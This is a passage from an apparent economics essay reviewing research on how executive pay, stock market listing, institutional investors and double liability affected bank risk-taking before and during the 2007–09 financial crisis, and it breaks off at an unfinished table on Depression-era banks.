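Fahlenbrach and Stulz also checked whether chief executives sold their shares before the crash. More than three-quarters reported selling none of the shares they held at the end of 2006, apart from shares they bought with options and sold at once. None of them reported hedging against a fall in the share price. On average they lost $31.5 million on their shares by the end of 2008, though the median loss was $5.1 million.

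Stulz used these findings in a 2012 debate with the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk. In the World Bank's *CEO Pay at Banks is Not to Blame for the Credit Crisis*, he argued that chief executives with so much of their own money at stake already had every reason to protect shareholders, so a larger stake would not have helped.

Bebchuk (2012) argued in *Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis* that executives could collect bonuses and sell shares based on short-term results, and keep the money even if those results later proved false. He also argued that because their pay depended only on what happened to shareholders, they had little reason to avoid losses that would fall on bondholders or the government.

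The evidence for the first complaint came mostly from *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010), which added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman had received since 2000. Newspapers had reported that the banks' collapse wiped out these executives' fortunes.

| Millions of dollars, at January 2009 prices | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–08 | 327 | 164 |
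| Net cash from selling shares and options, 2000–08 | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Net gain | 664 | 413 |

Shareholders who kept their shares throughout the period lost most of their investment. Both firms made executives wait five years before selling most of the shares they received as pay, but the executives had been there so long that they could sell some shares every year, and they did. Neither firm could recover the bonuses it had paid for the record profits of 2004 to 2006. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) found the same pattern at other large institutions that needed a rescue, where chief executives had taken out more before the crisis than they lost in it.

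Stulz replied in the World Bank's *Executive Compensation* with the example of Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld. Fuld sold shares and options for about $470 million before the crisis, but he still held about $950 million at the end of 2006 and lost all of it. Stulz asked why someone who knew the risks were excessive would have kept so much. Bebchuk and colleagues agree that Fuld and the other executives did not foresee the collapse. They argue that the executives had reason to accept some chance of a collapse in exchange for good results in the meantime.

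How quickly the executives sold matters more to that argument than how much they sold. From 2000 to 2007, the Lehman executives whose 2008 holdings are known sold about 23.5 million shares, or just under 3 million a year, and they still held 18.8 million. At that rate, selling the rest would have taken more than six years. The figure for Bear Stearns is similar. Executives selling at that rate had little to gain from inflating the share price for a few months, but they could still have gained from a strategy that paid well for several years and had a small chance each year of destroying the firm.

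Other studies give better evidence of short-term pressure. In *Risk Taking by Banks* (2011), Bhattacharyya and Purnanandam found that market-wide risk at US commercial banks doubled between 2000 and 2006. Banks heavily engaged in mortgage lending reported higher earnings per share, but their shares did worse than other banks' even before the crisis. Their managers earned a lot from pay plans that rewarded short-term earnings. The shares' poor performance is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers were simply serving shareholders. Bebchuk also cites work by Cziraki, who found that insiders at the banks most exposed to subprime mortgages began selling more shares in mid-2006. Fahlenbrach and Stulz start counting sales at the end of that year, so they would have missed the first of these.

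The two sides disagree less about Bebchuk's second complaint than they appear to. Stulz distinguished risk that makes shareholders poorer from risk that makes them richer but harms the financial system, and said that better governance can prevent only the first. If shareholders wanted too much risk, Stulz wrote, then "the problem was not compensation but the incentives of shareholders". Bebchuk replied in *Lucian Bebchuk’s Response on Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis* that banks did worse when their chief executives held more shares, as one would expect if pay ignored creditors. Both positions are consistent with risk-shifting, but they differ on whether to change what executives are paid in or to regulate the bank directly.

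Bebchuk added that comparisons between banks may understate the effect of pay, because almost all banks paid their executives in much the same way. This is a fair point, but it makes the claim that pay encouraged risk-taking hard to refute. Stulz pointed out that banks lost heavily on securities that nearly everyone considered extremely safe, so executives who were more cautious might have bought more of them.

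### Whether risk drives pay

*Yesterday's Heroes* (Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, 2015) explains why high pay and high risk could go together even if pay never changed an executive's decisions. An executive who dislikes risk will value $5 million in a volatile firm's shares less than $5 million in a steady firm's shares. The volatile firm therefore has to offer more, perhaps $6 million, to hire the same person.

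To test this, they used the volatility of a firm's shares many years earlier, which later pay could not have influenced, and found that higher volatility predicted higher total pay. An early version of the study, described by RealClearMarkets (2010), also found no sign that executives at high-risk, high-pay firms were exploiting their shareholders. Those firms had large insider and institutional shareholdings and scored no worse on governance than other firms.

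This is a good reason to distrust any simple correlation between the *amount* of pay and risk. It is less relevant to the mix of shares and options, which DeYoung and colleagues studied. It also doesn't show that shareholders were blameless. If firms with influential investors were riskier and paid accordingly, those investors had at least accepted the risk, and they used pay as one way to get managers to accept it too.

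In *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures during the Recent Financial Crisis*, Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch (2016) studied failure instead of share returns, comparing US commercial banks that failed with others that survived. The chief executive's shareholding had no direct effect on the chance of failure. Banks were more likely to fail when other managers held more shares, especially managers below the top level. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, by contrast, had found a link for chief executives but none for the next four executives.

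Differences between the banks may explain some of this. Most of the American banks that failed were small, while the 95 institutions, many of which the government propped up, had median assets of $15.5 billion. A manager a few levels down may also have more say over loans at a small bank, and less of a reputation to lose. But if the group whose shareholdings matter changes with the sample, neither result is firm enough to show whose pay a regulator should worry about.

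### Pay that resembles debt

Shares and options give executives part of what shareholders gain, but some other kinds of pay make them creditors. Many American executives are owed pensions and deferred salary that their company has not set aside in a protected fund. If the company fails, they have to claim this money alongside its other unsecured creditors. Economists call these debts to executives inside debt, and a bank executive who holds a lot of it has a reason to keep the bank safe.

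Jensen and Meckling pointed out that a manager who held the same fraction of a firm's debt as of its equity would gain nothing by shifting risk from one to the other. Suppose the bank in the earlier coin toss has $92 billion of debts and $8 billion of equity. Betting $20 billion on the toss raises the average value of the equity by $6 billion, at the expense of the creditors or their guarantor. An executive with 0.1% of the shares, worth $8 million, gains $6 million on average. The executive would also need to hold 0.1% of the debts, or $92 million, to cancel that gain.

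Few boards would grant a pension of that size, but a smaller one can be enough if it ranks behind deposits, so that the executive is among the first creditors to lose money. Suppose $80 billion of the debts are deposits, which the bank must repay first. If the bet fails and the assets drop to $80 billion, the depositors get everything and the executive's pension is worthless. The bet fails half the time, so a pension of $12 million would lose $6 million on average and cancel the gain on the shares.

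The evidence from the crisis on inside debt, or debt-like pay, is encouraging. Tung and Wang (2011) found, according to Bebchuk, that banks took less risk when their chief executives held more of it. Luo and Song report that, in the same study, incentives from shares and options no longer mattered once inside debt was included. If so, the results in Fahlenbrach and Stulz may reflect a lack of debt-like pay as well as large shareholdings. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) studied 371 US bank holding companies and found that those whose chief executives had more inside debt relative to shares in 2006 had a lower risk of default and did better in the crisis.

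These studies still compare banks that chose their own pay. Traditional banks are more likely to offer generous pensions, and an executive who thinks a bank might fail will ask for cash instead of a pension. Nobody has assigned pensions to bankers at random, so the closest substitute for an experiment is a change in the law.

### Pay rules in Britain and the European Union

From 2011, EU rules made banks defer at least 40% of a senior banker's bonus for three years or more, and pay at least half of the bonus in shares or similar instruments. Britain, then a member, later made its most senior bankers wait up to seven years for deferred bonuses and allowed banks to reclaim bonuses already paid. In 2014 the EU also capped bonuses at one year's fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders agreed.

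Deferring pay addresses Bebchuk's first complaint, because a bank can cancel an unpaid bonus if the profits behind it turn out to be false. It only partly addresses the second, because deferred cash resembles debt but deferred shares still reward volatility.

*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) found that banks covered by the British pay rules came to contribute less to risk across the financial system. More of their chief executives also left. Regulators were changing capital rules in the same years, so it is hard to attribute all of the fall in risk to the pay rules.

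The bonus cap seems to have had less effect. *Compensation regulation in banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023) found that banks made up for smaller bonuses by raising fixed pay. It found no reduction in risk-taking, although it describes this evidence as only suggestive. Turnover rose here too, mainly among chief executives of poorly performing banks. Fixed pay gives an executive less reason to gamble for a bonus, but it also leaves the bank with less pay to cut or cancel when it makes a loss. British regulators made that argument when they abolished the cap in October 2023. They kept bonus deferral, but in 2025 shortened it to four years for the most senior bankers.

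## Stock market listing and institutional investors

Share-based pay makes managers care about the share price, and a stock market listing gives them a price to watch every day. Shareholders of a listed bank can sell in seconds, while the owners of a private bank, often a family or a few local investors, first have to find a buyer. Analysts also question a listed bank's executives about profits every quarter. The best evidence on whether a listing makes firms take more risk comes from American banks, but the question also applies to AI labs that sell shares to the public.

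### Why listed and private banks are hard to compare

Listed banks are on average much larger than private ones, and size affects the kind of business a bank does. Two studies from the 2000s, by Kwan and by Nichols, Wahlen and Wieland, found no significant difference in risk between listed and private banks after controlling for size. *The Stock Market and Bank Risk-Taking* (Falato and Scharfstein, 2016) argues that those studies used the wrong measures. The studies judged risk by results such as bad loans and volatile profits, but in normal times a reckless lender's results can look as good as a careful one's.

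Better measures would not solve the whole problem, because banks choose whether to list. A bank in a boom town may sell shares to fund all the mortgages its customers want, and lending there is risky whoever owns the bank. Ambitious managers may also be more eager to list, because a listed bank can buy other banks with its own shares. Such banks might have become riskier even if they had stayed private.

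In *Are listed banks riskier than private banks?*, Mehran, Patel and Sorokina (2025) removed most of the difference in size by comparing listed banks small enough to have stayed private with private banks large enough to have listed. The listed banks were riskier before the crisis, and their risk rose more during it. However, their managers may still have been more ambitious than those of the private banks.

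### Banks that filed to list and then withdrew

A bank that wants to list first files its plans with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and then tries to interest investors. Some banks withdraw at this stage and stay private, though their prospects are often similar to those of the banks that go ahead. The final version of Falato and Scharfstein's *The Stock Market and Bank Risk‐Taking* (2025) compares how risk changed in the two groups. It covers 528 banks belonging to 276 holding companies between 1990 and 2012, according to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect.

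The measure of risk is unusually good. Government examiners regularly inspect American banks and confidentially rate each one from 1 (strongest) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market movements, and overall. A rating of 3, 4 or 5 counts as weak. Examiners can look at a bank's internal controls and lending standards, so they can give it a worse rating before any loan has gone bad.

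Suppose the average rating worsens from 1.8 to 2.1 at banks that list, and from 1.8 to 1.9 at banks that withdraw. Ratings at the banks that listed would probably have worsened by 0.1 anyway, so the estimated effect of listing is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The actual estimates below come from the 2016 working paper and cover the ten years before the crisis. That version also counted private banks that a listed bank had bought.

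| Comparison | Extra rise in the overall rating (higher is riskier) |
|---|---|
| Completed listings and purchases, against cancelled ones | 0.22 |
| The same, using only cancellations linked to falls in bank shares | 0.30 |
| Private banks bought by listed ones, against mergers that left a bank's status unchanged | 0.10 |

A rise of 0.22 is equivalent to about one bank in five dropping a full grade. The banks' accounts also show that those that became listed had lower capital ratios and relied more on short-term and volatile funding than banks whose deals fell through. The listed banks moved into riskier assets without growing faster overall.

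The timing fits too. In the five years before the announcement, the two groups were about equally likely to have a weak rating, and neither was getting worse. The share of weak ratings among the banks that became listed rose sharply in the year after the announcement and kept rising for the next three, while the share among the banks whose deals fell through did not change.

### Why the withdrawals can count as chance

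The comparison would be misleading if banks withdrew their offerings because they had become more cautious. Falato and Scharfstein therefore used a source of withdrawals outside the bank's control: offerings fail more often when bank shares in general do badly in the two months after the announcement. The timing of such a fall should have little to do with how much risk a particular bank wanted to take over the next several years. When they relied only on this source of withdrawals, the estimated effect was somewhat larger.

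A fall in bank shares could also be a warning of hard times, which might make every bank more careful. Falato and Scharfstein tested this with bank share prices a year before and a year after the announcement. If general conditions in banking were behind the result, those prices should have predicted later ratings, but they did not.

Examiners may be stricter with listed banks, but that could not explain why the banks' own accounts showed less capital and less stable funding. Becoming listed also did not usually change which agency supervised a bank.

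The small number of withdrawals is a more serious limit. The 2016 paper counted 406 banks whose parent companies completed an offering. If the published study counted them in the same way, only about 120 of its 528 banks were in the comparison group. The estimate for purchases is less than half the main one, and it is also limited because about half of the purchased banks had merged into another part of the buyer within two years and no longer had separate ratings. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

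### Higher profits first, lower profits later

Banks that became listed earned more at first. Six quarters after the change, their quarterly return on equity had risen by 0.9 percentage points relative to banks whose deals had fallen through, a large increase given the average of 2.9%. But on the same comparison, their return was 0.6 points below its starting level after three years and 1.1 points below after four. They also did worse than the comparison group in the 2007–09 crisis on every performance measure in the study.

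Profits did not decline in the same way at the banks that withdrew their filings, though these banks had presumably also filed at a good time. This suggests that the decline at the listed banks was more than the normal drop that occurs because companies tend to list after a good year.

Falato and Scharfstein attribute the pattern to short-term pressure. Suppose a bank can lend $1 billion for three years, either at 5% to borrowers who will all repay or at 7% to weaker borrowers who will all pay for two years, after which 8% of the loans will become worthless. The safe loans earn $50 million a year, or $150 million in total. The weaker ones earn $70 million in each of the first two years and lose about $16 million in the third, for a total of $124 million. Anyone who judges the bank after two years will prefer the weaker loans, even though they earn less over the full three years.

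Banks have an incentive to inflate their earnings by lowering lending standards, even when investors know they can do this. In a 1989 model by the economist Jeremy Stein, investors cannot see how a company produced its earnings, so they treat high earnings partly as a sign of lasting quality. They also expect every company to inflate its earnings somewhat, and they value its shares lower to allow for this. A bank that lends carefully therefore looks like a badly run bank with inflated earnings. This gives each bank a reason to lower its standards, even though investors are not fooled and shareholders would be better off if no bank did so.

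Short-term pressure can push banks to take more risk, because that is the quickest way for them to raise profits. In other industries, people who worry about short-term pressure usually expect it to make companies too timid, for example by leading them to cut research that will take ten years to pay off.

### Investors and chief executives in a hurry

Listing changes many things about a bank besides the short-term pressure it faces. A listed bank usually has more diversified shareholders, who may want more risk. It can also raise new equity more easily after a loss, which might make it sensible to take more risk. The 2016 paper could not rule out either explanation.

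It did find that risk rose more at newly listed banks whose institutional investors traded their shares quickly, whose chief executives often traded the bank's stock, and whose executives often said "short-term" when discussing results with analysts. The effect was also larger when interest rates were low, when banks struggle to earn good profits from safe loans. In the published study, risk rose more at banks whose chief executives had more short-term pay.

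Alpha Architect reports two further tests from the published version. Risk also rose at banks that had raised little new equity, so easier access to capital can't be the whole explanation. It also rose at banks whose insiders had sold few of their shares and still had much of their wealth in the bank, so a switch to diversified owners doesn't explain the change well either. All these banks had one change in common, which was that their shares now had a market price.

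Ratings also worsened by more than the visible changes in banks' accounts could explain. Some of the added risk was therefore visible to examiners but not to investors, in areas such as lending standards and the amounts set aside for future losses. Stein's model predicts this, because a bank gains nothing from inflating its earnings in a way that every investor can detect.

*The Fed Put and Bank Risk-Taking Evidence from the Loan Book* (An, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence on pay from another setting, the three weeks after the Federal Reserve's interest-rate announcements. Banks whose exposure to extreme losses fell after an announcement lent more to risky companies and on easier terms, mainly if they had short-term pay structures.

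### Listed banks in the housing boom

Supervisory ratings cover a bank's whole business, but Falato, Favara and Scharfstein (2026) looked specifically at mortgages, the market that caused the crisis. In *Bank Risk-Taking and the Real Economy*, they found that listed banks expanded mortgage lending and relaxed their standards much more than private banks did.

In the 2019 draft of their study, Falato and colleagues followed 3,693 banks and thrifts from 1999 to 2006, leaving out any that switched between private and listed status. They compared each bank's lending in the boom years of 2003–06 with its lending in the four years before. They compared banks only with others lending in the same county in the same year, so a surge in local demand for houses would affect both listed and private banks.

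| Outcome | Listed banks compared with private banks | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of mortgage lending in the boom | +9 points | 7.6% |
| Mortgage applications rejected in the boom | −2.5 points | 23% |
| Boom-time mortgages at least 90 days overdue at some point in 2007–10 | +1.4 points | 13% |
| Boom-time mortgages on which foreclosure began in 2007–10 | +1.1 points | 12% |

Mortgage lending by listed and private banks moved together until 2002, after which it rose sharply at listed banks and hardly changed at private ones. Listed banks also expanded faster in the riskiest kinds of loan, such as interest-only mortgages and loans to subprime borrowers. The results were similar when the study compared only banks of overlapping sizes. The rate at which listed banks sold their mortgages to other investors increased by less than it did at private banks, so mortgage sales do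 not explain the difference in lending.

The later defaults matter because a low rejection rate could just mean that a bank had good applicants. Among loans with similar credit scores, down payments and other recorded features, those from listed banks defaulted more often. Listed banks had therefore also taken risks that the usual statistics did not capture.

Falato and colleagues calculated that if listed banks had expanded only as fast as private ones, total mortgage lending by the banks in the sample would have fallen slightly in 2003, grown moderately for two years and dropped by 14% in 2006. That would have erased most of the boom, but the calculation assumes that private banks would have lent the same amount. They might have lent more with less competition from listed banks. The sample also leaves out independent mortgage companies, which don't take deposits and made many of the loans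 that later defaulted.

### What happened to the counties

The damage reached people who owned no bank shares. In 2002, listed banks made about 92% of the mortgages in a county at the upper quartile and about 70% in one at the lower quartile. In the 2019 draft, a gap of that size was associated with house prices falling about 3 percentage points a year faster between 2007 and 2010 in the county where listed banks had the larger share, and employment falling a little over half a percentage point a year faster. Car sales and other retail sales also fell more there.

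These estimates have changed between drafts. In the 2018 draft, the same effects were about 5 points for house prices and 1 point for employment. The published study still reports effects on employment and consumption, but the changes are a reason to trust the direction of the effects more than any one number.

Listed banks may also have chosen to lend in places that were heading for a deeper recession anyway. Falato and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, and by using old state laws that had made it easier or harder for out-of-state banks to open branches. With both methods, they found a deeper bust where listed banks had been more important. But they did not find a significantly stronger boom in employment or house prices with either method, which fits poorly with the claim that reckless lending caused the bust by first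 inflating the boom.

Listed banks may instead have cut lending everywhere after making losses, which would have hurt the counties that depended on them even if local lending had been sound. The higher default rates suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Either way, local workers and shopkeepers were harmed in ways that banks had no reason to take into account.

Unlike the drafts, the published study includes a quasi-experiment, a comparison that uses a change in circumstances instead of random assignment. Based on this and on differences among the listed banks, Falato and colleagues attribute listed banks' extra risk to institutional ownership and to pay in shares and options, which led banks to put more weight on their short-term share performance. In 2019, they had said they could not rule out diversified shareholders or cheaper capital as the explanation.

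The drafts' own evidence on short-term focus was weaker. Their main measure counted how often executives used words such as "short-term" and "quarter" compared with words such as "long-term" and "year". But bankers often use "short-term" to describe interest rates or borrowing, so a bank with fragile funding could appear focused on the short term. The results did hold for a narrower list of words (daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly), and for banks whose shareholders and chief executives traded more.

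### Institutions that trade and institutions that stay

If institutional ownership makes banks riskier, the effect should depend on which institutions own them. A pension fund that plans to hold a bank's shares for fifteen years has different interests from a hedge fund that may sell next month.

In *Institutional Investor Horizon and Bank Risk-taking* (2021), Pathan, Haq and colleagues sorted institutions by how quickly they replaced the shares in their portfolios. They studied 833 US bank holding companies from 1991 to 2013, excluding 2007 to 2009 from the main analysis. Risk was up to 15% higher where short-term institutions held more of a bank, and up to 6% lower where long-term institutions did.

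Banks with more short-term shareholders also bought about 40% more mortgage securities without government backing and had almost 10% more bad loans. Their chief executives had slightly higher dollar and volatility incentives. Both incentives were about 4% lower at banks where long-term institutions held more shares. These differences in pay seem too small to explain much of the difference in risk.

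Banks with more short-term shareholders were riskier but had worse share returns, and those with more of these shareholders in 2006 also did badly in the crisis. If this was risk-shifting, it is odd that shareholders did worse even in ordinary years, when the extra risk might be expected to bring higher returns.

Short-term investors may prefer risky banks, and Erkens and colleagues could not rule this out as the explanation for the pre-crisis risk they found at firms with more institutional ownership. *Institutional Ownership and Tail Risk Comovement in Banks* (2025), by De George and co-authors, gives some evidence against it. Institutions invested more in banks that were larger, older and better capitalised and had steadier share prices, and a bank's willingness to make risky loans did not seem to influence them. This finding covers institutions as a whole, though, and those that traded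 frequently may have had different preferences.

### Extreme losses that spread between banks

*Institutional Ownership and the Propagation of Systemic Risk among Banks*, a 2019 working paper by De George, Reiter and colleagues, mainly studies whether banks' shares collapse on the same days, rather than the risk that a single bank takes. Simultaneous collapses make it hard for any bank to raise equity just when they all need it. The paper uses two measures. The first is how a bank's shares move on the worst 5% of days for bank shares in general, which is about 12 trading days a year. The second is the number of days on which the bank and the whole sector both do very badly.

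Where institutional ownership was one standard deviation higher, these measures were 13% to 19% higher in the following year. The link was two to five times as strong for institutions that traded a lot. It was absent for "dedicated" institutions, which hold large stakes for a long time and may have made such collapses less likely. The link appeared only where ownership was spread among many institutions, none of which had much reason to watch the bank closely.

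Their explanation is that when a fund loses money on one bank, or its own investors want their cash back, it may sell its other bank shares too, which spreads the fall in prices. So the result does not show that institutions had told banks to take more risk. De George and colleagues say that institutional ownership transmits danger between banks, but they don't claim that it creates the danger.

A test for cause and effect used the border between two share indices. The Russell 1000 contains the 1,000 largest American companies and the Russell 2000 contains the next 2,000, so two companies of almost the same size can be in different indices and attract different amounts of money from index funds. Institutional ownership still predicted joint collapses. But index funds trade little, so this test is weaker evidence about the active traders who seemed to matter most.

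The published version also reports that, in recessions, banks with more institutional ownership slowed their lending more, became harder for outsiders to understand and took more risk. That would help explain why counties that relied on listed banks had a deeper bust.

### Listed banks since the crisis

Mehran and colleagues, whose data run to 2019, found that listed banks may no longer have been riskier than private banks after the crisis. They suggest that new rules and tougher supervision were partly responsible. This is plausible, but many other things changed in those years, and bankers had fresh memories of the crisis.

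According to their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, listed banks failed less often in the crisis than private ones, even though they were riskier. Listed banks had higher z-scores, which indicate safety, but the summary also counts the z-score among the measures on which they looked riskier. Perhaps they survived because they could raise money from shareholders by selling new shares, or because the government was more willing to help them with taxpayers' money. A low failure rate is therefore not good evidence that a bank had been careful.

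### Pressure from owners who can leave

Short-term pressure fits this evidence best of the three readings. Profits rose and then fell, investors could not see some of the risk, and the effects were strongest where shareholders and executives could sell soon. Shared misjudgment explains less, because examiners were already giving newly listed banks worse ratings before the crisis. Private banks lending in the same counties also had much the same information about house prices but did not expand in the same way.

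Risk-shifting could still be part of the explanation. None of these studies tests it directly by comparing banks whose owners bear different shares of the losses. The safety net also makes short-term pressure more dangerous, because without it a bank that chased quick profits might immediately have to pay more for its funding and lose much of the gain.

It is less clear whether short-term pressure counts as shareholder power. Such pressure works by the same means, the threat that shareholders will sell, support a takeover or replace the board. Rules that make managers answer to shareholders evidently also make them answer to short-term ones. In the 2016 paper, risk rose more at newly listed banks with fewer insiders on the board and fewer barriers to takeover. Pathan and colleagues found that the link between short-term holders and risk was weaker where shareholders had weaker rights.

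Many owners lose from this short-term pressure, even though shareholder power is supposed to serve their interests. An investor who sells while profits are high may gain at the buyer's expense, if the buyer takes those profits at face value. In Stein's model even the seller gains nothing, because buyers expect managers to inflate current profits and so pay less for the shares. Shareholders as a group would then be better off if they could see the loan book, or could commit to judging managers over ten years. In that sense short-term pressure is a failure of shareholder power, caused by owners who have plenty of influence over managers but know little about what those managers are doing.

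Long-term shareholders lose from short-term pressure, so they have reason to demand longer-term pay and more disclosure about lending. But they have no such reason to stop risk-shifting that profits them over ten years.

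## What changes when owners bear more of the losses

If risk-shifting explains why banks with powerful shareholders took more risk, shareholder power should increase risk most where owners can count on a safety net, and less where a failure would cost them more. Laeven and Levine found a similar pattern with deposit insurance, which was associated with more risk only at banks with a large owner. Other researchers have studied banks that could expect a government rescue, and earlier American banks whose shareholders could lose more than they had invested.

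### Governance scores and the safety net

Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues (2018), in *Corporate governance of banks and financial stability*, found that shareholder-friendly governance led to more risk at larger banks and in countries with generous safety nets. They concluded that these banks were trying to shift risk to taxpayers. The details below come from their 2014 working paper, *Corporate Governance and Bank Insolvency Risk*, which covers banks in 22 countries from 2004 to 2008.

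Anginer and colleagues scored each bank on 44 governance items, in the same four groups that Beltratti and Stulz used, and related the bank's risk to its score a year earlier. They compared each bank with itself in other years, not with other banks as Beltratti and Stulz had, so a lasting trait, such as a cautious culture, can't explain their results.

Banks became riskier when their scores rose, with lower z-scores and distances to default. Among the four groups of items, only the board items had their own significant link to risk. The average effect was modest. Each additional point was associated with a z-score at most about 2.7% lower. The average American bank's score rose from 23.3 in 2003 to 26.5 in 2007, partly because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened the rules for boards and auditors. By this estimate, that rise would have lowered the bank's z-score by at most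 8%.

The average score outside the United States hardly moved, so much of the change in governance happened at American banks, during the boom and crash in American house prices. The estimates allow for national growth and for anything that affected every country in the same year, but a housing bust centred on the United States could still distort them. The data also run to the end of 2008, so a fall in distance to default that year could reflect losses from the crisis as much as the risk a bank had taken beforehand.

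### Large banks in countries that could afford a rescue

The link between a higher score and more risk was stronger at banks with more than $50 billion in assets, at least when Anginer and colleagues measured risk by distance to default. Their estimates imply that at small enough banks, a higher score went with less risk. Small banks have insured deposits too, so this pattern suggests that expected rescues of big banks mattered more than deposit insurance.

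The link was also stronger in countries with healthier government budgets, and strongest at large banks in those countries. Suppose a large bank in a country with a budget surplus and a small bank in a country with a large deficit make their boards equally shareholder-friendly. The large bank's creditors can expect a rescue and may not charge much for extra risk, so its shareholders would keep most of the gain. The small bank's creditors have more reason to worry about losses, so they may charge more for the risk and leave shareholders with less of the gain.

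Bank size is a weak test by itself. Large banks had the best access to complicated mortgage securities, so a shared misjudgment could have hurt them most. They also attracted more institutional investors, some of whom wanted quick profits.

The budget result is harder to explain in those ways, because there is no obvious reason why impatient investors would have more influence in countries with sound public finances. But tax revenue rises in a boom, so a healthy budget can be a sign of one. Anginer and colleagues also found some evidence that lending by banks with higher governance scores rose and fell more closely with the economy. The apparent effect of a government being able to afford a rescue may therefore partly be the effect of a boom.

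### Thinner equity and riskier loans

As banks' governance scores rose, the value of their assets became more volatile, more of their loans went bad, and their ratio of tangible equity to assets fell. The fall in the equity ratio is consistent with risk-shifting. The banks did not grow significantly faster or rely more on short-term borrowing from the markets.

In booms, banks with higher scores also reduced their capital ratios more and reported fewer bad loans. Anginer and colleagues suspect that these banks understated bad loans to preserve their reported capital and keep lending. If so, the understatement looks at least as much like a response to short-term pressure as like risk-shifting. But perhaps more of their borrowers could repay while the economy was growing.

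*Corporate governance and bank capitalization strategies* (2015), by the same team, looked more closely at capital, using data from 2003 to 2011. Banks had less capital if they had few barriers to takeover, a medium-sized board, and a chair who was not also the chief executive. They had more capital if the chief executive had more wealth in the bank's shares and options, perhaps because such executives feared losing their own money. However, US banks had less capital if the chief executive had a stronger volatility incentive.

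One of Anginer and colleagues' results does not fit the theory well. They predicted that a board that serves only shareholders would keep paying dividends after a large loss, but banks with a medium-sized board and a chair who was not the CEO tended to cut their payouts. They suggest that these banks had too little capital left to keep paying, or that regulators forced the cuts. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation only after their prediction had failed. They also did not try to establish whether governance had caused the low capital, or whether shareholders who liked risk had chosen both the governance and the low capital.

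### What the guarantee was worth

If shareholders gain at the safety net's expense, banks that are friendlier to shareholders should get more valuable protection from it. To test this, Anginer and colleagues estimated in their 2014 paper what a fair insurer would charge to guarantee each dollar of a bank's debts for a year. The fair price was higher at banks with higher governance scores, especially among large banks.

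This evidence is less independent than it looks. The estimate uses a version of Merton's option method, which relies on nearly the same inputs as distance to default, so a bank that moves closer to default will almost automatically appear to have a more valuable guarantee. It also assumes that somebody will cover the bank's debts. Stronger evidence would be that creditors charged large, shareholder-friendly banks less for the same amount of risk.

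### Comparing banks with other companies

Shareholder-friendly governance could increase risk in any industry, since managers may be more cautious than their shareholders want. Anginer and colleagues cite a 2008 study by John, Litov and Yeung, who found that non-financial companies took more risk and grew faster where the law protected investors better. The extra risk may have been useful at those companies. If shareholder-friendly governance increased risk more at banks than at other companies, that would suggest that the safety net was adding to the effect.

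The published study compared banks with non-financial companies, and Anginer and colleagues say the comparison confirmed their findings. Both kinds of company have limited liability, but few manufacturers can expect the state to guarantee their debts. The comparison can't completely isolate the effect of the guarantee, because banks also have far more leverage.

They also examined banks' risk around a change in governance rules that the banks had not chosen. This addresses the objection that shareholders who like risk might choose both a shareholder-friendly board and a dangerous strategy. In the working paper, they had tried to answer that objection by using the average governance score of other banks in the same country and year as an instrumental variable. That instrument is much like Laeven and Levine's and has a similar weakness. A rule change is better evidence that governance affects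 risk, though it doesn't by itself show who was meant to pay for the losses.

The published study also linked shareholder-friendly governance to systemic risk, a bank's contribution to trouble across the financial system. An expectation of rescue could explain this link, because governments find it hardest to let a bank fail when many others are in trouble. But the banks could also have got into trouble together because they had all misjudged the same mortgage securities.

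### Double liability

Until 1933, most American bank shareholders had double liability. If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could lose the whole investment and owe up to $100 more to the bank's depositors and other creditors. Senator John Sherman, an architect of the 1864 law that set up the national banks, said the rule was meant to prevent "hazardous operations".

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) reports that supervisors collected the money shareholders owed and that courts generally upheld the supervisors' claims. Shareholders who sold after a bank had got into trouble still owed the money, and in some states a seller stayed liable for up to a year in case the buyer could not pay.

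The earlier coin toss illustrates the effect on risk-shifting. A bank with equity of 8 bets 20 of its assets. If the bet fails, creditors are short by 12, and the owners now have to cover that shortfall up to a set amount.

| Most that owners owe after a failure | Owners' average result from the ±20 bet | Creditors' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limited liability) | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 |
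| 12 | 8 | 0 |

The safer ±5 bet gives the owners 8 on average. With no extra liability, the larger bet gives them 6 more than that. An extra liability of 8, equal to their whole equity, cuts this gain to 2. The gain disappears only when the extra liability reaches 12, which is enough to repay every creditor.

In practice, the extra sum depended on a share's face value, which left out profits the bank had kept. At the state-regulated banks that Aldunate and colleagues studied, the face value of the shares was about half of total equity. But these banks were much less leveraged than modern ones, and their debts averaged 82% of assets in 1928. For every $100 of assets, their owners typically had $18 of equity and could owe about $9 more.

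Unlike a capital requirement, double liability brings in extra money only after a bank has failed. That money can't absorb the losses that lead to the failure, so if double liability makes failures rarer, it must do so by changing how people behave. It also affects powerful owners directly, since a family with 40% of the shares would face 40% of the extra liability. A bank can often meet a capital requirement without any more of that family's money.

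Double liability could also backfire. Depositors who expected the owners to repay them might watch the bank less closely or lend it more. Rich people might avoid bank shares, leaving them to people who could not pay. Martin Van Buren, a former governor of New York, warned in 1839 that double liability might attract shareholders of "low character". Later research does not support that fear, according to Aldunate and colleagues.

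### Four thousand banks in the Great Depression

To test whether double liability worked, Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. They matched six states with ordinary limited liability to six neighbouring states with double liability. Because some states lay in two Federal Reserve districts, this gave eight pairs, each within a single district. They compared only banks of similar size within each pair and followed them from the end of 1928 to February 1933.

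| Outcome | Share of banks with double liability | Difference with limited liability |
|---|---|---|
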